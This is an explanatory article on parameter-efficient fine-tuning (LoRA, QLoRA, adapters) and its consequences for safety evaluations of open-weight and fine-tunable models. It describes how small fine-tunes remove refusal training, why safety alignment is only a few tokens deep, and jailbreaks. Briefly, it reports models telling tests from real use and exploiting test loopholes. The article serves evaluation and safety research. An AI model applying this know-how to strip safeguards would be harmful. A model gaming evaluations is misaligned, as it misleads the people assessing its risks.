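# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and what it means for evaluating AI models

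## Models, safety training and evaluations

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is a family of methods for changing a trained AI model's behaviour with limited computing resources. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's internal numbers, called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. PEFT trains only a small set of added or selected parameters and leaves the rest fixed. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used version, adds the product of two small trained matrices to a large one. Companies use these methods to adapt a general model to a particular job, such as answering customers or summarising medical records. The same methods can also weaken the training that leads a model to refuse harmful requests, which complicates safety testing before a model's release.

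### Weights and the two stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a program made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a weight as the strength of one such connection. An algorithm sets the weights during training by repeatedly measuring the error in the model's output and adjusting them slightly to reduce it. The finished model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of these numbers and a much shorter program that runs them. Anyone who has the file can run the model and can change how it behaves by editing the weights.

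Developers set a model's weights in two main stages. In pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of varied examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently and has broad general knowledge but has not been specifically trained to answer questions or refuse requests. In post-training, developers refine the base model through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which uses a reward signal to make some outputs more likely and others less likely.

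Fine-tuning a model costs far less than pretraining one. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, whereas DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning its V3 model. These figures describe different systems, so their ratio means little, but the difference in cost helps explain why far more people can fine-tune a model than pretrain one.

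Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as its developer intends. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *Second Key Update*, 2025). If raters consistently rate a polite refusal above bomb-making instructions, the model learns to refuse similar requests. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they write attacks on their own model and train it to resist them. However, human ratings can be inconsistent, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts whose wording gets round a refusal. According to developers' own figures, attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time.

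Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite several studies indicating that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and others that found this knowledge hard to remove afterwards. A model that declines to explain how to culture a dangerous virus may therefore still contain the explanation. But post-training can add skill as well as shape conduct. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues observe that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this stage.

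### Three forms of release

People usually use a model as part of a larger system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and access to the web. Any effects of safety training are in the model's weights. Other safeguards are outside the weights, including filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, software that monitors conversations, and checks on who may hold an account. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues describe this combination as defence-in-depth, meaning that if one layer fails, another may still prevent the harm. How many layers stay in place depends on how the developer releases the model.

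With a hosted model, the weights stay on the company's servers. Users send and receive text through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software reach the model. The company controls every layer and can repair a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI simply went back to the previous version, as Casper and colleagues recount.

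Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer supplies training examples, and the company trains the model on its own machines and hosts the result. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe this kind of access as letting users "query and finetune models without full weight access". The company keeps its filters and monitoring, and it can inspect the training examples. But the customer can now influence the weights, which produce the model's refusals. Researchers use the term "tampering" for changes to a model's weights or internal activations that weaken its safeguards, whether by accident or on purpose. Casper and colleagues note that several published demonstrations of tampering used fine-tuning services of this kind.

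Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer may publish a filter alongside it, but the person running the model decides whether to use the filter, and Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable. No company sees the prompts. The developer also cannot, in practice, withdraw the model after release. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI could not delete those copies. The remaining safeguards are in the weights themselves, which the person running the model can fine-tune.

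Open weights also have large benefits. They spread control of the technology more widely and let outsiders do research that a hosted service would not allow. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, for example, independent groups could study the safety of a system close to the frontier. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by six to twelve months. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that China had embraced such models and that researchers saw this as narrowing the capability gap with the United States.

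### Two kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the model's refusals, or the filters around it, stop harmful output. The same model can give alarming results on one and reassuring results on the other. For example, it might have expert-level knowledge of virology but reliably refuse to share it. An evaluator who only asked that model direct questions would get refusals and learn little about its knowledge of virology.

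Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get the best performance a model is capable of. They may write better prompts, allow more attempts, supply tools or fine-tune the model. Too little effort produces a falsely low result. Bengio and colleagues list evaluations "designed to elicit full model capabilities" among the common elements of AI companies' safety frameworks. Elicitation has become harder, however. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability.

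WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is a capability evaluation. Li and colleagues built the benchmark with academics and technical consultants for more than $200,000. Every question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%. The questions avoid the most dangerous material. Their writers looked for knowledge that is a precursor to it, a component of it or closely related to it, and experts removed anything they considered sensitive. To mark a question, the evaluator compares the scores that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest-scoring letter as the model's answer, so a written refusal does not affect the result.

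Li and colleagues could check in part whether such questions are a fair stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and they tested two models on both these and the public set. Each model's accuracy was similar on the two sets, before and after unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model). That is decent evidence, though from only two models. Low scores are still easier to interpret than high ones. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help much with a weapon, but one with a high score may be unable to put the facts together into a working sequence of steps.

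In the same experiments, the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-34B scored 76.3% before unlearning and 30.9% after. Random guessing would score between roughly 23% and 27% in 95% of attempts, so 30.9% is close to chance but still above it. Comparisons between papers need some care because the size of the test varies. Li and colleagues count 1,520 biology questions, while *ICCU* (2026), a paper on another unlearning method, gives 1,273.

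StrongREJECT is a safeguard evaluation. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 requests that the major providers all prohibit, in six categories that include violence, disinformation and illegal goods. The model under test answers each request, and a second language model grades the answer. The grader records whether the answer is a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the evaluator computes

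score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal thus scores 0 however well written it is. An answer with a middling 3 for specificity (0.5 after rescaling) and a full 5 for conviction (1 after rescaling) scores 0.75. The average over all the requests is the model's result.

Souly and colleagues designed the measure this way because many earlier studies counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer was gibberish. They compared several automatic graders with the median judgement of five people on 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT grader overstated it by 0.01. Researchers still use the rubric. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints it with an instruction that the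 grader choose the higher rating when in doubt.

Because the StrongREJECT formula multiplies non-refusal by quality, the score depends on both a model's readiness to comply and its ability to do so. A model that no longer refuses can therefore score low if it has also lost much of its competence, and jailbreaks can cause this loss. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreak methods on a model whose safety training had been removed, so any fall in the score had to come from lost ability. The methods that worked best against other models' refusals tended to reduce ability the most. A low StrongREJECT score is thus weak evidence that the safeguards are intact, unless the evaluator also checks that the model still works.

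A person with internet access could answer the requests well within an hour, so a high score is evidence of failed refusals but little evidence of rare or dangerous expertise. An evaluator needs a test such as WMDP-Bio to measure that expertise. The set of requests is also small, so it fixes a model's average only to within about 0.05 with 90% confidence. Souly and colleagues advise developers to add larger tests before they draw conclusions about a model's robustness.

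### From the tested version to the altered ones

People commission evaluations for assurance, meaning confidence that a model has a stated property, justified by evidence others can examine. Some developers have begun to set out such evidence in safety cases, a practice that Bengio and colleagues trace to fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, for a claim about how a model or system will behave. For example, a developer might claim that a model gives no meaningful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and support the claim with a StrongREJECT score near 0 and a WMDP-Bio score near 25%.

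Those numbers come from one set of weights. If the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, other people can produce new sets of weights that no evaluator has seen. Li and colleagues' unlearned models scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio, but they state that their method does not stop someone from teaching the hazardous material back to an open model. The low score, though correct for the models they tested, may not hold for an altered copy.

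PEFT makes fine-tuned copies of a model cheap to produce and easy to share, and a popular model may have many of them. Evaluators cannot test every copy, especially those that don't exist yet. They have to reason from the version they have to versions that others might make, and it is hard to say how much a result for one version proves about the rest.

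## How parameter-efficient fine-tuning works

PEFT costs less than full fine-tuning mainly because it uses less memory. A computer needs to hold a model's weights in memory to run it. Fine-tuning all the weights also requires holding several more numbers for each one, and these take up much more memory than the weights themselves.

### The memory cost of full fine-tuning

At each step of training, the computer calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the model's error. A program called an optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Adam, one of the most popular optimisers, also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, to make the adjustments steadier.

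Training a model with Adam in mixed precision, which combines fast 16-bit numbers with more precise 32-bit ones, takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, according to *ZeRO* (2019). *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks this down into 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two averages. Running the model requires only the 2 bytes for the weight, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB to run and 128 GB to fine-tune this way. These figures exclude activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text, because the memory they take depends on the length and number of the examples.

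Published memory totals depend on what is counted. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA requires more than 780 GB. That is 12 bytes per parameter, which equals the 16 bytes minus the master copy. Either total far exceeds the memory of a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip most people use for training. The professional GPU in the paper's experiments had 48 GB.

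Full fine-tuning also produces a new file as large as the original model. A copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, takes up 350 GB. Hu, Shen and colleagues calculated in *LoRA* (2021) that a company with 100 customised versions would need 35 terabytes of storage.

All PEFT methods reduce memory use in the same basic way. *Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library for these methods, explains that the optimiser adjusts only the added or selected parameters. The computer therefore needs master copies and running averages only for those parameters. BitFit trains only the model's existing bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its results. Most other methods add new parameters and differ in where they add them.

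### Adapter layers, prefixes and soft prompts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts work mostly by multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which are grids of weights.

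*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) added two small new layers to each existing layer in this stack. Each inserted layer takes a vector of d numbers, reduces it to a much shorter vector of m numbers, applies a simple non-linear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original vector. This takes 2md + d + m parameters. With d = 1,024 and m = 64, the total is 132,160, while a single full matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 has more than a million. The new weights were set close to zero at the start, so that each inserted layer at first passed its input on almost unchanged. Training could fail if the initial weights were too far from zero.

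They tested the method on BERT, a 330-million-parameter model, with the GLUE collection of language-understanding tests. Training the inserted layers gave an average score of 80.0, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, and changed only 3.6% as many parameters for each task. The extra layers slow the model down because the computer has to run them one after another. Hu and colleagues measured the delay on a version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. It was 2% to 3% when the computer processed 32 long inputs together, but 21% to 30% when it processed one short input at a time, which is closer to how a chat service works.

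Prefix tuning leaves the model's layers unchanged and adds to what they process. A written prompt influences a model because the model computes activations for the prompt's tokens, and later tokens draw on these through attention. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained such activations directly instead of writing a prompt. They added a few extra positions before the text and learned a vector for each position at every layer. With 0.1% as many trained parameters as full fine-tuning, this did about as well at turning tables of data into sentences. On summarising news articles, it scored 35.05 against 37.25 for full fine-tuning on a measure of overlap with human summaries. Training 2% as many parameters narrowed the gap to 1.2 points.

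*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) simplified the idea further by training vectors only at the input. A "soft prompt" of five vectors for an 11-billion-parameter model has 20,480 parameters. In the paper's experiments, which mostly used prompts of 100 vectors, the method lagged well behind full fine-tuning on small models and matched it at 11 billion parameters. The trained vectors need not correspond to real words, so a person can't type them into a chat window and needs access to the model's internals to use them. Both prefixes and soft prompts also reduce how much other text the model can handle.

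### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA changes the weight matrices, but only in a restricted way. Suppose that W is a matrix with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning can add any matrix of the same size to it. Hu and colleagues instead compute

W' = W + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The person doing the training chooses r, the rank, and usually makes it far smaller than d or k. W stays fixed while the optimiser adjusts B and A. Their product has d rows and k columns, so one can add it to W entry by entry.

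For example, let W be a 3 by 3 matrix and let r be 1. If B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (3, 0, 1), the rows of BA are (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). BA has nine entries computed from six trained numbers, and every row is a multiple of A. This is true whatever values training gives A and B, so the update can't have rows that point in unrelated directions.

A reduces the input vector to r weighted sums, and B turns those sums into a change in the output. The rank therefore limits how many independent features of the input the update can respond to and how many independent directions it can move the output in, but not how far the output moves. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains that the size of the update depends mainly on α, not r. So a rank-1 adapter can have a large effect if the desired change lies along one direction, as some accounts propose for refusal.

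At the start of training, B contains only zeros and A contains random numbers, so their product is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each depends on the values in the other. Dividing by r lets people try different ranks without readjusting the other settings each time.

Earlier work had suggested that large trained models can adapt to a new task by changing in only a few directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that the updates to each weight matrix would also have a low rank, so a restricted update might be enough. On GPT-3, they tested ranks from 1 to 64 with WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries. With LoRA on two of the attention matrices, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. When they compared a rank-8 adapter with a rank-64 one, the strongest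 direction in each overlapped substantially and the others mostly did not, which suggests that the extra directions contained a lot of noise. They did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and noted that retraining the whole model could well do better for a language absent from the pretraining data.

They also compared LoRA with the other methods on GPT-3. MultiNLI, the second test here, asks whether one sentence follows from another.

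| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | WikiSQL accuracy (%) | MultiNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,255.8 | 73.8 | 89.5 |
| Bias terms only | 14.2 | 71.3 | 91.0 |
| Trained vectors at the input | 3.2 | 63.1 | 88.6 |
| Trained vectors at every layer | 20.2 | 70.1 | 89.5 |
| Inserted adapter layers | 40.1 | 73.2 | 91.5 |
| LoRA, smaller | 4.7 | 73.4 | 91.7 |
| LoRA, larger | 37.7 | 74.0 | 91.6 |

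Results varied between runs by about 0.5 points on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI, so LoRA and full fine-tuning are effectively tied on WikiSQL. On MultiNLI, full fine-tuning scored below even the bias-only method. This is odd, because full fine-tuning can adjust far more parameters than the other methods, and it may mean that its settings were poor. The table is good evidence that LoRA works, but weaker evidence that no other method works better.

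### Worked sizes and the merged model

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B and A have 32,768 entries each, so LoRA trains 65,536 parameters, or 0.39% of the number of weights in the original matrix.

Llama 3 8B, a later open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers. The attention part of each layer has four matrices (query, key, value and output), and people often apply LoRA to only the query and value matrices. The query matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, so at rank 8 LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters for it. The value matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 1,024, which adds 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 40,960. The total is 106,496 per layer and about 3.4 million for the model, or 0.04% of its parameters. Hu and colleagues' formula gives 4.2 million because it is for square matrices. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the adapter takes up about 7 MB, compared with 16 GB for the model.

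Adapters can also be much larger than this. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, includes adapters for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B with rank 256 on every weight matrix. These have 0.70 billion parameters, nearly 9% of the model and about 200 times as many as the example above. Knowing that someone "used LoRA" therefore gives little idea of how much they could change the model.

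After training, a person can multiply B by A, scale the product and add it to W. The merged model has the same number of matrices as the original, in the same shapes, and runs at the same speed. Inserted layers and prefixes remain visible as additions, but nothing in the structure of a merged file marks it as adapted. Someone would need the original file as well to subtract one from the other and find the low-rank difference. Anyone with the adapter can reverse the merge by subtracting the same scaled product.

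The alternative is to keep the adapter separate from the base model. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, but anyone who already has that model needs just the small adapter file. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up 354 GB in this form instead of 35 terabytes. Thinking Machines describes how a single server can hold one copy of the base model with many adapters and apply a different one to each customer's request. Dettmers and colleagues published adapters for 32 fine-tuned models alongside their paper. The same base model can therefore behave in many different ways, depending on an adapter that may be thousands of times smaller than the model and that an evaluator may never have seen.

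### Training over a 4-bit model

LoRA eliminates most of the memory needed for gradients and running averages, but the computer still has to hold the frozen weights. QLoRA compresses these weights. Dettmers and colleagues stored each one in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which reduces the number of possible values from 65,536 to 16.

QLoRA divides the model's weights into blocks of 64, scales each block by its largest absolute value, and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 levels. Trained weights tend to follow a bell curve around zero, so QLoRA spaces the levels to match. Each block also needs a stored scaling constant, and QLoRA compresses those constants too, which brings the average to about 4.13 bits per weight.

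During training, the computer converts each matrix back to 16 bits when needed and does the arithmetic at that precision. The error signal passes back through the frozen weights to B and A, which stay in 16-bit form and are the only matrices that change. Across LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, the average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, was 53.1% with 4-bit storage and 53.0% with ordinary 16-bit LoRA, so compressing the model caused no detectable loss on this test.

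The savings for an 8-billion-parameter model, with the 3.4-million-parameter adapter described above and without activations, are as follows.

| Method | Frozen weights | Trained parameters at 16 bytes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | none | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| LoRA | 16 GB | 0.05 GB | about 16 GB |
| QLoRA | 4.1 GB | 0.05 GB | about 4.2 GB |

Actual memory use is somewhat higher. Dettmers and colleagues measured 5.0 GB for a compressed 7-billion-parameter model, while the same arithmetic gives 3.6 GB. Even so, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on one professional GPU in 24 hours, and report that fine-tuning a 33-billion-parameter model takes less than 12 hours on a consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory.

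LoRA saves much less computation than memory. For a square matrix W with N rows, Thinking Machines counts 3N² multiplications per token in full fine-tuning, with N² each for running the model forward, passing the error back and finding the gradient for W. LoRA skips the third step and adds a little work for A and B, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr. With N = 4,096 and r = 8, that is 67% of the full amount. LoRA cuts the memory for the 8-billion-parameter model by seven-eighths but the computation by only a third. This difference matters for any law that sets its thresholds in computation.

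### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Researchers have disagreed about how much performance is lost with LoRA in return for these savings. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, reviews the earlier evidence. Ding and colleagues (2023) ran more than 100 tasks on T5-base, a small model, and LoRA scored 1.96 points below full fine-tuning on average. The review also cites a 2022 finding that earlier reports of equal performance had often used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to report its score. Those reports also rarely tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

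Biderman and colleagues' *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) is the best-known case against the equivalence of LoRA and full fine-tuning. According to the same review, they trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, using both continued pretraining (further training on a large body of text) and instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good answers). Adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning in both. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. They also found that accounting for 90% of the variation in full fine-tuning's updates took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. So full fine-tuning does not naturally produce low-rank updates on such material, even if a low-rank update can sometimes reach the same score.

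Thinking Machines suggests that LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning until the training data contains more information than the adapter can store, which would explain most of these results. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank adapters improved at nearly the same rate as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters did too at first but then fell behind, and this happened sooner at lower ranks.

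An adapter's parameter count limits how much it can memorise. Thinking Machines cites research in which neural networks could store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that text contains about 1 bit of new information per token. At those rates, the 3.4-million-parameter adapter could memorise about 7 million tokens, which is ample for thousands of short examples but far fewer than the trillions of tokens in pretraining. This calculation gives only the order of magnitude, because the storage figure comes from artificial data and very long training, and because a model can learn a skill without memorising every example.

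The choice of matrices also matters. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and many people copied them. Thinking Machines found that an adapter on the attention matrices alone did worse than one on the feed-forward matrices alone, even when both had about 250 million parameters. Dettmers and colleagues had already found that LoRA on the query and value matrices could not match full fine-tuning of LLaMA 7B, while LoRA on all the main matrices could. The 3.4-million-parameter adapter is therefore useful for showing the arithmetic, but it is a weak test of what LoRA can do.

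When Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1, as far as the noise in such training allowed anyone to tell. The explanation is again the amount of information the adapter has to store. If each attempt yields a single right-or-wrong signal, then 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store them. Bengio and colleagues observed that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training, so a person with a small adapter may be able to reproduce some of those gains, at least where answers are easy to check.

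The experiments were careful and searched separately for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every condition, but they have limits. The supervised experiments measured how well the models predicted text and did not test their answers, and two models with equal prediction scores may perform differently on a particular task. The reinforcement learning experiments covered only mathematics. Thinking Machines also has an interest in the result, because it says it wants to make fine-tuning widely accessible.

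Two methods can also appear to perform equally because a study is too imprecise to detect a difference. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of image models, single training runs had suggested that LoRA matched full fine-tuning only in larger models. That pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated each run with three random starting points. For the larger model, full fine-tuning scored 0.698 and LoRA 0.679 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the uncertainty in the difference was 0.060. These results don't show a difference between the two methods, but a real gap of several hundredths in either direction would also fit the data.

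*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites evidence that LoRA is also more sensitive than full fine-tuning to its settings, above all the learning rate. The effect can be large. In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, Bach and Tran (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on common-sense questions, and its average accuracy with LoRA was 66.8% at rank 16 but only 50.8% at rank 32 and 54.8% at rank 64. With DoRA, a variant that separates the size of the weights from their direction and uses LoRA to adjust the direction, accuracy was 68.3%, 46.2% and 48.6% at the same ranks. A higher rank gives an adapter more capacity, so these drops must come from unstable training rather than too little capacity.

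Two models can also reach the same score and still differ in other ways. According to research cited in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, models trained with LoRA during instruction tuning stay closer to what they learned in pretraining, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more closely. *LoRA vs Full Fine-Tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (Shuttleworth et al., 2024) addresses such structural differences. A benchmark for the new task would miss them because it measures only what the training was meant to improve.

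### LoRA as a stand-in for a richer attacker

An evaluator may want to know what a well-funded attacker could do to an open-weight model, but have the budget for only a few LoRA runs. If one of those runs produces a harmful model, the attacker could do the same and perhaps more, so the result is a lower bound on the risk.

A failed run is harder to interpret than a successful one. The model may be resistant, or the evaluator may have chosen a poor learning rate, adapted too few matrices or stopped too soon. If the evaluator has ruled out such mistakes, what the failure shows depends on what the attacker wants. Changing how a model responds usually takes a modest set of examples, and for that purpose LoRA on all the main matrices seems to work nearly as well as full fine-tuning. If LoRA fails there, that is fair evidence that full fine-tuning on the same data would fail too.

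Teaching a model a large body of knowledge it lacks is closer to continued pretraining, where Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning even at rank 256. If a developer kept virology papers out of a model's training data, and an evaluator used a small adapter to test whether someone could put the knowledge back, a low score on a biology test might reflect the size of the adapter. An attacker with a large collection of papers and enough GPUs for full fine-tuning could get a higher score.

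Even an attacker who can afford full fine-tuning might prefer LoRA if they want to change a model's behaviour and keep its other abilities, because LoRA disturbs those abilities less. A worst-case estimate should therefore use the most harmful result from several methods, since the most expensive method may not be the most dangerous.

The most direct check is to run full fine-tuning on the same data at least once and compare the results. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes 128 GB of memory plus activations, which a laboratory with a few data-centre GPUs can provide. The largest open-weight models may need more memory than the laboratory has, so an evaluator might compare the methods on a smaller model of the same family and assume that the gap stays the same as models grow. Dettmers and colleagues' results give some reason to be cautious about that assumption. On a broad set of written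 instructions, LoRA slightly outscored full fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, by 55.4 to 54.9. With the 11-billion-parameter version, LoRA scored 60.7, while the published figure for full fine-tuning was 62.0, from a run they did not repeat.

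## Why a small change can undo safety training

An adapter with far fewer parameters than the model it modifies can remove most of the model's refusals, so safety training must in some sense be easy to reverse. Researchers have looked for an explanation in how many directions fine-tuning needs, the first words of an answer, where safety behaviour is located in the weights, and how much data each stage of training uses. Almost all of the evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, much smaller than an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b.

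### Fine-tuning in a few dimensions

LoRA grew partly out of research on how few numbers fine-tuning has to adjust. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured the intrinsic dimension of a task for a given model, which is the smallest number of adjustable values that is enough to learn the task to a chosen standard. They wrote the model's weights as

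θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where θ₀ is the full list of pretrained weights, z is a much shorter list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that spreads any change in z across all the weights. Training adjusts only z. If d is 200, the model can move in only 200 directions, and chance picks those directions. The researchers looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, for example, the target is 76.5%.

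RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, needed 207 numbers to reach the target on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. BERT-Base, an earlier and smaller model, needed 1,608. Larger models generally needed fewer numbers, and when researchers pretrained a version of RoBERTa from scratch, it needed fewer as pretraining went on. Pretraining therefore seems to supply most of what a model needs for a later task, leaving little for fine-tuning to add.

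These figures are for language tasks, not safety. The 90% standard is lenient on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets about half the answers right. A change with few dimensions isn't necessarily low-rank, because P spreads z over every weight matrix and the change to each matrix can have full rank. The result makes it plausible that a small change could remove refusals, but it applies equally to adding them, so it doesn't explain why safety training in particular would be fragile.

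### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. They tested the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

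Starting an answer with a refusal makes a model much less likely to give harmful content, even if the model has had no safety training. The base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made each answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The figures for the base Gemma were 85.4% and 1.0%. In ordinary text, a sentence that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, and the models had already learned this in pretraining. A developer can therefore make a model appear safe by teaching it little more than a few opening words.

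To find out whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions of each model token by token. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researchers gave both versions the same request and the same beginning of a harmful answer, then calculated the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions:

KL = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

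Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained and base versions assign to token v, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose only two tokens were possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a harmful answer. If the safety-trained version gave them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the base version 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence would be about 1.14. If both versions gave the same probabilities, the divergence would be 0.

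In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained version continues it much as the base version would. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write example answers have no reason to start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the later harmful text that would be penalized. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then quickly undoes the habit of opening with a refusal, because the gradients are largest on the opening tokens. In one run, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

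Low divergence later in the answer is not conclusive, because the middle of a text often leaves little doubt about the next word and any two competent models might agree there. But different training can raise the divergence. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama on examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, divergence at later tokens increased, and the model produced harmful content only 2.8% of the time after a five-token harmful opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from changing the training procedure in three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression of unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's measure. Safety training can therefore affect later tokens more than it usually does. Even so, Qi and colleagues' improved Llama remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

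A model's internal activations may also contain more information about harm than its output suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmfulness in the activations grew stronger as a harmful answer went on, but they were clear only when a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn was inserted. The shallow part of safety training may be the connection between this information and the model's choice of words.

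### Stock refusals and their retention

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that refusals are easy to lose because they are so uniform. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". Among its answers to 1,000 ordinary requests, the most common opening appeared only about 1% of the time.

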